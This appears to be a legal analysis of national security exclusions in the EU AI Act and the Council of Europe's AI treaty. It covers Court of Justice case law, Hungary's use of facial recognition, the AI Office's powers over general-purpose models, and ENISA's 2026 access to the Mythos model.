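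This works better for a temporary surveillance order than for a law about products. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou shows how much public security and national security overlap. Under EU legislation, public security covers threats to the functioning of institutions, the survival of the population and military interests, all of which could also count as threats to national security. Only the seriousness and timing of the threat then separate the two, and a developer cannot know either when it puts a system on the market. Intelligence services also increasingly work with the police, so one operation may serve both purposes.

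In France, a 2024 law extended algorithmic surveillance to foreign interference, which the parliamentary intelligence committee called an "omnipresent and lasting threat" (Prabu and Wisniak's translation). A threat that is everywhere and never ends looks more like the permanent risk that the Court assigns to public security. The government would have a stronger case if it pointed to particular foreign operations.

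The same reasoning applies to a powerful, privately owned AI model. A general fear that someone might misuse it would not meet the 2022 test, however important the model was, but evidence of an imminent attack might. However, the Court developed this test to decide when a state may store everyone's data. The AI Act's exclusion depends on a system's purpose, and an intelligence service can have a national security purpose even when there is no specific threat. Prabu and Wisniak want litigants to ask courts to apply the stricter conditions, including prior judicial authorization and time limits, to the Act as well. A court could accept the Court of Justice's definition of national security without accepting all of these conditions.

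### Does Article 2(3) go against the case law?

Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act removes a distinction the Court had drawn. The Court has long held that security exceptions to EU law must be interpreted strictly, and on her reading, its 2020 judgments confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, with no private company involved. Article 2(3) excludes national security systems regardless of who supplies or uses them. She considers the case law part of the EU's primary law, which ranks with the treaties and overrides an ordinary regulation such as the AI Act. Member state governments had tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, and she sees both texts as a response to the Court.

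The political history is persuasive, but the legal conclusion is less so. The Court was interpreting the scope clause of the 2002 directive, and in the same judgments it acknowledged that a different clause could produce a different result. In 2006 it had held that the EU's older data protection directive did not cover airlines' transfer of passenger records to the United States. That directive excluded processing for state security no matter who carried it out. The Court explained in 2020 that the 2002 directive differed because it excluded only state activities. The AI Act's clause expressly covers any type of entity, so it is much closer to the clause in the older directive.

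The 2020 cases concerned companies that the law compelled to process their customers' data, whereas a firm that sells image-recognition software to an intelligence service does so voluntarily, and the service may then run the software on its own computers. The judgments do not establish that every such sale must fall under EU product rules. Before 2024 the EU had no general AI law, and it is hard to see why the treaties would oblige it to regulate this group of products once it had decided to regulate others.

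Vogiatzoglou's view has better support in the principle that merely mentioning national security cannot make EU law inapplicable. The Court repeated this principle in its 2024 Protectus judgment, and two of its advocates general relied on the same approach in 2026. Advocates general advise the judges, who are free to disagree.

The first opinion concerned Estonia's restrictions on equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The mobile operator Elisa could not keep its existing equipment beyond set deadlines or introduce new 5G technology without approval, according to Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash*. The EU's telecommunications code has its own clause preserving national security powers. MediaLaws' *5G infrastructure, national security and EU constitutionalism* explains that Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta nevertheless rejected the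 idea that Article 4(2) placed the restrictions outside EU law. She did find that Estonia could order the equipment's removal if it had real evidence of a threat, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*. The CJEU's summary notes that the operator would in principle get no compensation unless the burden was disproportionate. The judgment still appears to be pending.

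The other opinion, from Advocate General Andrea Biondi, dealt with a Lithuanian law passed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Lithuania had excluded one company from a contract for cars and another from a contract for railway equipment because of alleged links to hostile foreign entities. The CJEU's *Communiqué de presse n° 122/26* (2026) reports his view that the EU's procurement legislation did not govern these security grounds, but that EU law still applied to them. In his view, a state may let its chosen security body issue opinions that bind other authorities, but the body must examine each case individually and proportionately and give reasons, and the company must be able to challenge the decision in court.

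Biondi's approach could reconcile Article 2(3) with the case law. The AI Act would not apply to a system bought only for national security, just as the procurement legislation did not apply to Lithuania's security grounds. If the government's decision also affected a field that EU law regulates, such as telecommunications or public contracts, it would still have to be proportionate, reasoned and open to judicial review. The two opinions also bear on the claim that exemptions put security agencies in charge, because their own laws empowered Estonia and Lithuania to act against private companies, and neither needed an exemption from a civilian AI law.

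The Court may therefore be more likely to interpret Article 2(3) strictly than to strike it down. It could insist on the word "exclusively" and apply its own definition of national security, as the European Commission's guidelines already do. Annulling the clause would be a bigger step because it would impose the Act's duties on activities legislators deliberately left out. No court appears to have ruled on the question yet.

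Vogiatzoglou also expects companies that supply both the police and intelligence services to need two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not, and she doubts that the second would be profitable. She overstates the need for two versions, because an intelligence service may use a compliant product and a supplier can sell the same version to everyone. It is still plausible that companies with many civilian customers would have little incentive to build a non-compliant version. Her argument is much less reassuring about companies that sell surveillance tools only to governments.

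### What applies even if the exclusion is valid

The AI Act adds to existing data protection law without replacing it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's separate directive on police data also exclude national security, but the Court's case law limits these exclusions. If an intelligence service requires an internet provider to scan its customers' traffic with an AI model, the provider must still comply with data protection law, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also applies. A civilian data protection authority can therefore retain power over the provider even though the AI Act does not cover the system.

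Vogiatzoglou would go further and apply data protection law whenever a private company or the police first collected the data. This would cover a large share of intelligence work, because agencies get much of their data from others. The 2020 judgments clearly support her on the company's own storage and transfer of data, but are less clear about what the agency later does with the data on its own computers. She also accepts that data protection law does not cover AI systems that process no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU.

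The European Convention on Human Rights applies to state activity even when its purpose is national security. The Convention belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate organization from the EU, and its court sits in Strasbourg. A government can cite national security to justify interfering with private life, but it has to show that the interference was provided for by law and necessary in a democratic society. In May 2021 the Strasbourg court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no body independent of the government had authorized it. The Council of Europe's newer AI treaty has its own national security exemption, but states that use it are still bound by the Convention.

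When a system is exempt from the AI Act, human rights and data protection law still give people some rights against misuse, but the maker no longer has a duty to check the product in advance. The European Court of Human Rights usually hears a case years after the surveillance took place, and only if the applicant has first tried the national courts. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and secure, but it does not require a maker to put a face-recognition system through a conformity assessment before selling it.

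### How courts and governments have responded

After the 2020 judgment, the case returned to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The French government tried to avoid the judgment by asking the French judges to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. They refused on 21 April 2021, but stated that the French constitution remained supreme and that they would set aside an EU rule if it deprived a constitutional requirement, such as preventing terrorism, of effective protection.

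The judges did not have to carry out that threat, because they found that France faced a danger serious enough to justify storing everyone's data. They ordered the government to reassess the danger regularly and to stop requiring wholesale storage of traffic and location data for ordinary crime. From October 2021 the prime minister ordered the storage by decree, for a year at a time. The French judges had also let investigators of serious crime use the stored data, but in 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in the Garda Síochána case that police may not use data stored wholesale for national security in such investigations. The Court made France state its reasons for the storage and revisit them, but most of the data remained in storage.

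The Pegasus spyware, which breaks into phones, exposed a wider gap. In 2021 journalists reported that its targets in Hungary included reporters and lawyers, and researchers later found it on the phone of a Polish opposition politician. Governments repeatedly refused requests from a European Parliament inquiry, citing national security. In June 2023 Parliament called for a common definition of the term. Vogiatzoglou considers the affair a bad precedent for using national security to avoid EU oversight.

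The 2020 judgments offered limited help against such software. An agency that breaks into a phone itself does not need to order a telephone company to do anything, so its actions fall under national law and the Convention. The same would be true of many AI tools that an agency buys and operates on its own. More specific EU legislation can give the Commission another basis for action. Barki (2026) reports in *Infringement procedure against Hungary for failing to comply with EMFA and AVMSD* that the Commission has opened a case under the European Media Freedom Act. The Commission complains, among other things, that Hungarian law does not adequately protect journalists' sources and confidential communications.

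Hungary's use of facial recognition raised a different problem, because the government did not need the exemption. In March 2025 parliament amended the law within 24 hours so that authorities could ban Pride events and identify attendees. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, participants risked a fine of up to €500, and the authorities could use facial recognition against suspects in all petty offences, which include jaywalking and attending a banned march.

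A European Commission spokesman soon promised that the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, heise online's *Pride parades* reported. Another spokesperson said in Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* that whether Hungary's facial recognition plan breached the AI Act would depend on whether the police identified people live or from recordings. Hungarian police ask a forensic institute to identify a person, which sounds like a search after the event, but Prabu and Wisniak describe the law as enabling live identification and as a possible direct breach of the Act's ban.

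As of February 2026, Hungary had not invoked national security, though commentators warned that it easily could. Such a claim would have been weak, since policing a march is normally a matter of public security and the government had presented the measure as child protection. The AI Act therefore applied.

Enforcement was harder. A case can reach the Court of Justice if a national court refers it or the Commission sues. A European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2025) reports that Hungary's supreme court considered a dispute over the ban on Budapest Pride to be outside the Court's jurisdiction. The supreme court also upheld the police ban on the Pride march in Pécs, but the march went ahead anyway. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* recounts that, before the Pécs march, the rights groups ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties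 Union again urged the Commission to open infringement proceedings under the AI Act. The Commission does not appear to have done so.

The Court did rule in 2026 on a related case, the Commission's challenge to Hungary's 2021 law restricting LGBTQ content. ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice* reports that the Court found several breaches of EU law, including a breach of the GDPR. Péter Magyar's government replaced Viktor Orbán's in May, and on 13 October parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). Removing them would take away the main reason for using facial recognition at a Pride march, but would not by itself end its use for other petty offences.

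Hungary has relied on national security more openly in immigration cases. The Court's judgment in Bukla (C-26/25) concerns foreigners whom the security services have labelled a threat. Matevžič (2026) explains in *Bukla (C-26/25)* that neither the foreigner nor the immigration office learns the reason, because the file is classified, and that the security services' opinion binds the office. Judges can read the file, but the foreigner cannot answer undisclosed allegations. Matevžič, who works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that has contested this system for seven years, presents the judgment as the latest confirmation of a right to know. The Court had already held in 2013, in a case about the free movement of EU citizens, that a state must tell the person at least the essence of the grounds against them. An AI system that flags people for a security service would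 make that duty harder to meet, since the officer who signs the opinion may not know why the software flagged someone.

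## Who can act under EU law against a dangerous general-purpose model

Face-recognition cameras and phone spyware have a recognizable use, so a court can ask whether that use served national security. This is harder to ask of general-purpose AI models, the kind of AI most likely to become strategically decisive. The AI Act uses that term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The same model may plan holidays for one customer and find security flaws in power-grid software for another. The Act regulates these models in a separate chapter, and the AI Office, a civilian body within the European Commission, supervises them.

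### Whether the exclusion covers models

A model is the result of training. An AI system, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters, is a working product that contains a model. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, but it does not mention models.

Read literally, the exclusion does not affect the model rules. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya gives this reading good support. Two other paragraphs of Article 2 exclude research and development, and both name "AI systems or AI models". The preamble makes the same distinction, since Recital 24, on security, covers only systems, while Recital 25, on research, covers both. On this reading, a company that sold a general-purpose model only to a defence ministry would still have to document it and, if the model were powerful enough, assess and reduce its risks.

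The opposing argument is that the exclusion exists because the treaty leaves national security to the member states, and that reason applies to a model as much as to the software around it. It would be odd if the Commission could examine the model inside an intelligence service's tool but not the tool itself. The omission of models may also be an oversight, because the exclusion dates from 2021 and the negotiators added the chapter on models later. However, the research exclusions do mention models, which makes an oversight less likely. No court appears to have settled the question.

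The opening sentence of Article 2(3) protects the member states' national security competences "in any event" and does not distinguish systems from models, so the Commission could not use the model chapter to decide which model a spy agency may run. But a company could not use that sentence to escape duties that come with sales to the public, because it protects the competences of states.

The two readings therefore lead to different results only for a model supplied in the EU exclusively for security purposes. The Act covers today's frontier models under either reading because they have millions of civilian users.

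A model that matters to security tends to have more duties under civilian law. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes foreseeable harm to public health and public security. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model enters this category. The Act includes any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can add others with comparable capabilities or impact. Recital 110 lists help with weapons development and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks, so unusual hacking ability is a reason for the AI Office to supervise a model.

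The general-purpose category has a gap unrelated to the national security exemption. ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins, and Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. Its training took about 10²⁴ operations, enough to count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines if it generated language. It generates proteins instead, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present.

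### What the AI Office can do

Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that day it could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The AI Office normally begins with talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with providers the "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet their duties.

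If talks fail, the AI Office can use Article 91 to demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The office can then evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member states. The text on ai-act-law.eu allows this if the information the office received is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can request access through an API, an interface for sending queries to a model, or by other technical means, including access to the source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the Commission's draft procedural rules also covered the computers that host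 a model and its weights, the numbers learned in training.

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request that a provider reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. On that wording, the Commission could request a withdrawal in an emergency before it had finished testing the model, though it would need evidence to defend the decision in court. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before any request is made. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

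These requests are close to orders because providers can be fined for ignoring them. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

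A company willing to pay a fine could still refuse to recall its model, because the provider has to carry out the recall. A recall would also do little if the developer had published the model's weights, since anyone with a copy could keep using it.

The office also has limited capacity. Christoph says the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and that even fewer outside experts can test frontier models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

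### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change the powers over models, the fines that support them, or the date of 2 August 2026. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates that the Commission alone is competent for general-purpose models, so a national regulator cannot order a recall of one under the Act.

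The amendment mainly extended the AI Office's authority over AI systems. The office now has sole charge of systems, such as an AI developer's own chatbot, whose provider or another company in the same group also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

For these systems, the office has powers that Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly grant over models. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's authorization where national law requires it. They may also order a company to give access to a system and explain it. To enforce such decisions, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

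The member states made one of these powers optional. An early draft required the office to open proceedings whenever it had reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a later compromise only allowed it to do so, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The adopted law kept the optional version.

Several exceptions leave national authorities in charge of sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and certain systems that police or border authorities provide themselves. The new powers concern systems, so the national security exclusion clearly applies to them, whereas its application to models is in doubt. AI Office inspectors could examine a company's public chatbot but not a version built solely for an intelligence service.

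### A commercial model, an intelligence service's version and a state's own model

Suppose an American developer sells access to a frontier model throughout the EU, and several European armies subscribe. Articles 91 to 93 allow the AI Office to demand information, test the model and request its withdrawal. The armies' subscriptions do not remove these powers, because the developer does not supply the model exclusively for defence. National regulators supervise most of the systems that other companies build on the model, but not the model itself. An intelligence service that considers the model dangerous may act against the developer only if national law allows it to.

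The AI Office is in a weaker position before a model is released, because the Act's exclusion for research and testing also covers models. A developer that used its best model only internally in the United States could argue that the AI Office could not evaluate it yet. But according to the European Commission, providers must report the most advanced models once they know they are building them, so the AI Office might learn of a dangerous model some time before it could insist on testing it.

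Suppose the developer retrains the same model on intercepted messages and delivers it to a member state's intelligence service as part of a tool for analysts. The Act does not apply to the tool because the tool's only purpose is national security. The AI Office keeps all its powers over the commercial model and could have it withdrawn across the EU, but the intelligence service could keep using its version.

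If the exclusion covers only systems, and the retraining was extensive enough to produce a new model, the developer may have to give the Commission documentation for the retrained model inside the tool. If the exclusion also covers models, the developer has no such duty. The Commission would have trouble enforcing the duty in any case, because Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a state to withhold information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The bodies that could act against the service's version are those that national law puts in charge of the service, such as a minister, a parliamentary committee or a court.

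In the last example, a government trains a model in its own data centre and lets only its military and intelligence services use it. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the model rules apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and this government has not offered its model to anyone. Recital 97 also treats a model as placed on the market once its developer puts its own system containing the model into service. But here the system falls outside the Act, and the clause on national competences would protect the government anyway. The AI Office therefore has no realistic basis for acting, however dangerous the model is. Control rests with national institutions and, where the model affects people's rights, with the courts that apply the European Convention on Human Rights.

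That result depends on how the government obtains and uses the model. If it bought the model from a contractor, the contractor would arguably have placed it on the market, and the dispute over systems and models would arise again. If it let the police use the model to investigate burglaries, the police system would fall under the Act. If it published the weights or sold access to companies, it would become a provider like any other.

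### How the EU dealt with Mythos

The most cyber-capable American models appeared before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. In early May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to discuss the cyber risks of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier could only say that once the AI Office's enforcement powers started, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

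OpenAI was more forthcoming and offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported on 11 May that the Commission did not yet know whether ENISA, the AI Office or its own digital department would receive it. That uncertainty, three months before enforcement began, suggests the Commission had no settled plan for who would test such models.

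Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organizations to test Mythos ahead of a wider release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the decision on 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, and an ENISA source told Agence Europe that nothing had been confirmed. Later that month, the US order that took two Anthropic models offline also cut off ENISA. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version.

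ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, and Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). But Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier and that ENISA did not get the newer version 5.1.

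A European public body could test Mythos, but by agreement with Anthropic. Access came more than five weeks after the Commission gained the power in August to demand it, and there is no public sign that the Commission used that power or that the AI Office itself tested the model. The prospect of enforcement may have helped the negotiations, though Anthropic had made its offer two months before August.

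ENISA, unlike the AI Office, does not enforce the AI Act. A request to reduce a risk under Article 93 depends on an evaluation under Article 92. If ENISA's voluntary tests found something alarming, the Commission could use the findings to justify opening a formal evaluation, but it would probably still have to carry out that evaluation before requiring Anthropic to reduce the risk.

ENISA is also a civilian agency. The publicly known European response to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, came from the Commission and its cybersecurity experts rather than from defence ministries or intelligence services. Bloomberg reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency with access to the model, which does not rule out earlier testing by a national cybersecurity agency. No member state appears to have used its own security law against the model.

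The US order showed that the Commission's access to American models depends on the US government, and the AI Act cannot change that. The Commission can fine an American company for denying it access, but it cannot override a US order forbidding that access. A company that refused because of such an order could fairly argue that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent.

### What a national government could do on its own

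A member state can act without waiting for the AI Office if its own statutes allow it. It might bar a model from public networks, order power companies to stop using it, or require a domestic developer to hand over a copy. A state without a suitable statute would have to pass one, because Article 2(3) does not grant these powers.

The AI Act leaves some room for national restrictions even outside national security. Under Recital 9, national law may limit the use of certain AI systems if it complies with EU law and pursues legitimate aims other than the Act's own. Recital 9 would be an awkward basis for banning a model over its hacking capabilities, since the Act already treats serious risks to public security as systemic risks. A government would do better to rely on national security and produce evidence of a specific threat.

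The AI Office could not veto or reverse such a ban, because its powers under the model chapter apply only to providers. The Commission could sue the member state before the Court of Justice under its wider role of enforcing EU law. The developer could also challenge the ban in a national court, which could refer questions to the Court of Justice. Judges might then look for real evidence of a threat, as Advocate General Ćapeta did in the Huawei case.

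A government might also want to keep a dangerous model in use. If the Commission requested a recall, the government could invoke national security to keep the copies its own intelligence services ran. It could not use the same argument to protect a favoured national company's sales to the public, because those sales are not exclusively for security purposes.

The AI Office could also negotiate safeguards for a model across the whole EU while a national government banned the same model at home. The AI Act has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them over whether the ban is excessive or the safeguards are too weak. A case before the Court of Justice can take years, and the ban would remain in force in the meantime unless a court suspended it.

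## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding treaty on AI. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, the 46-member organization behind the European Convention on Human Rights, but countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. The Convention places duties on governments, which must carry them out through their own laws and agencies, whereas the AI Act regulates companies and users directly.

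Under the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must ensure that systems that could significantly affect people's rights are documented, and that people can contest decisions and complain to an authority. An independent body must oversee compliance. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the treaty creates no new human rights but helps governments apply existing ones to AI.

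### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch government's treaty database still listed 21 in late October (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Fifteen are Council of Europe members outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU itself, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

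According to the Council of Europe (2026), only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. It is therefore not in force at the end of 2026.

The EU's ratification does not count towards the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the Union should become a party, so the three ratifications have to come from the nineteen Council of Europe members outside the EU. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, found it hard to imagine the US Senate approving any major new human rights treaty. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, considered US ratification highly unlikely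 under the Trump administration but expected the treaty to find enough ratifications elsewhere.

### What Article 3 covers and leaves out

Article 3 first requires each party to apply the treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of private companies acting on their behalf. The treaty therefore covers a city that hires a contractor to score welfare claims.

For all other private companies, a party must address the risks but can choose how. It may apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. Norway and the EU chose the first option, which the EU will implement through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, object that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report makes clear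 what these measures could be. The report does mention administrative and voluntary measures, but this hardly answers their concern, since a government could cite a voluntary industry code as its measure.

Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption comes with the "understanding" that these activities comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions and processes. The explanatory report applies the exemption regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can also cover a contractor.

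Paragraph 4 excludes national defence automatically and without conditions, whereas the security clause lets each government choose whether to apply the treaty. Suppose an intelligence service uses AI to look for foreign spies in travel records, while the army uses AI to identify enemy vehicles. The government could apply the treaty to the intelligence service and make it assess risks and answer to the independent oversight body. If the government chose not to, the service would still be expected to respect human rights law. The army's system would be outside the treaty whatever the government decided, although national law could impose similar duties on it.

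The "understanding" in the security clause adds little protection, because it refers only to international law that already applies to the country. It may not even be a strict condition, since the clause uses the words "with the understanding that", while a later article on federal states introduces a condition with "provided that". The explanatory report is firmer, requiring any interference with human rights to have a basis in law and, where the applicable treaties demand it, to be necessary and proportionate. But the report also states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. If a government ignored the understanding, other parties could argue that it had lost the exemption, but the treaty provides no court to decide this and requires parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

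A government can also use the exemption without telling anyone. The treaty requires each party to make a declaration about private companies and to report regularly on how it applies the rules to public authorities and companies. It does not require a party to list the activities it has left out for national security reasons.

The security clause exempts activities "related to" national security, which is looser than the AI Act's requirement that a system serve such purposes exclusively. The drafters tried to narrow the clause in the explanatory report, under which the treaty still applies to dual-use systems insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security. It also applies to ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake. Counter-terrorism policing is therefore as hard to classify as it is under the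 AI Act. Courts in the EU can use the Court of Justice's definition of national security, but the treaty has no definition for other countries to use.

### How governments negotiated the exemptions

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence drafted the treaty between 2022 and March 2024. The organization's member states could vote, while eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part as observers. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell describes the Commission and the United States as the dominant participants.

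The EU insisted on the national security exemption, and the United States argued against it. The Commission initially lacked clear instructions because EU governments were still arguing over the same question in the AI Act, and they never gave it a mandate to include national security in the treaty. Babická and Giacomin likewise report that the Commission lobbied to exclude systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with the AI Act.

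American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, though the United States eventually gave in. They gave two reasons, according to Hoxtell. They wanted to prevent countries that disregard human rights, such as China, from joining without accepting limits on their security services. They also thought that democracies hoping to set a global standard should not exempt themselves on security grounds. This account comes from interviews and may present the American side too favorably.

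The EU has kept to its position since then. The Council of the European Union instructed the Commission not to discuss security activities, or take any position on them, in the Conference of the Parties, which will oversee the treaty. Its decision also describes these activities as "excluded from the scope" of the treaty, although Article 3 only makes it optional for governments to apply the treaty to them. The EU has in effect treated security activities as automatically excluded, as defence is.

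The two sides swapped roles over private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted to exclude them unless a government opted in. Lamont adds Israel to the countries that sought to limit the treaty to public bodies. US negotiators could accept binding rules only on government use, because Congress was still debating how to regulate AI in general. Negotiators adopted the opt-in model, but the Commission secured a requirement that each government declare its choice.

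According to the explanatory report, the defence exclusion has a different origin, as the drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which places national defence outside the organization's remit. They added that international law still covers military AI. Babická and Giacomin reply that the statute does not stop human rights law from applying to defence. They also worry about autonomous weapons and about military technology that is later put to civilian use.

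Governments kept civil society organizations out of the drafting group but let them comment on drafts and speak in plenary meetings. Hoxtell credits them with the reference to human rights and democratic institutions in the security clause. The organizations still warned, in an open letter quoted by Lamont, that exempting both companies and national security would leave people with "little meaningful protection". Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the treaty's principles and obligations were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether anyone could enforce them. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

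### Comparison with the European Convention on Human Rights

The critics' main legal argument is that a new human rights treaty from the Council of Europe should not fall below the standard of the Council's own European Convention on Human Rights. The Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations (CINGO), which represents civil society at the Council, made this argument during the negotiations in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023).

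The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so a government has to justify each restriction of rights as lawful, necessary and proportionate. Judges give governments some latitude but don't exempt whole areas of activity. Even in wartime, a government may suspend only some of its duties, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. CINGO therefore proposed that the AI treaty either omit national security or list it as a ground for restricting rights, subject to the same tests.

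The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to its own members, and the AI treaty expressly preserves existing rights. A Norwegian wrongly flagged by an intelligence service's software could still bring a privacy case to the European Court of Human Rights. But the AI treaty would not have required the service to assess the software's risks or document the software for an oversight body. Without such records, the person might never discover the mistake or be able to prove it.

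The answer is weaker for countries outside Europe, as CINGO pointed out, because the European Convention does not bind them. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the explanatory report names among the treaties that cover national security. However, the United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. Of the four countries, only Canada allows individuals to complain to the UN committee that monitors the Covenant. The treaty's "understanding" about human rights would therefore offer little protection to foreigners whom American agencies monitor abroad.

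Governments could reply that judges usually apply the European Convention after something has gone wrong, while the AI treaty requires records and risk assessments in advance, which could expose how an intelligence service works. But the treaty already allows for secrecy. Documentation goes to bodies authorized to see it, and the people affected receive it only where appropriate. Governments may also adapt their measures to the circumstances, so an existing intelligence watchdog could probably have handled the oversight confidentially. The Council of Europe took a similar approach in its 2018 update of its data protection convention, which covers national security and defence but allows exceptions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate.

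The EU's constitutional argument is also only a partial answer to the objection. It explains why the Commission could not negotiate about national security, but the member states, which already accept Strasbourg's scrutiny of their intelligence services, could have negotiated that part themselves. This would have been less convenient, since they would probably have had to join the treaty alongside the EU, whose right to join alone rests on its exclusive competence over the subject.

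CINGO is therefore right to object to the breadth of the security clause, although the clause takes away no existing right. The objection also applies to the defence clause, since the European Convention on Human Rights binds armies too. The Council of Europe's founding statute gives governments a stronger reason to keep military policy out of the organization's work, but they still gave the European Court of Human Rights authority over human rights violations by soldiers.

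### Civilian and military AI at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly also separated civilian from military AI in 2024, but it adopted a resolution on each. Resolution 78/265, which the United States proposed and the Assembly adopted by consensus in March, promotes safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the non-military domain. It has no separate exclusion for national security, so its wording can cover a civilian intelligence service's software.

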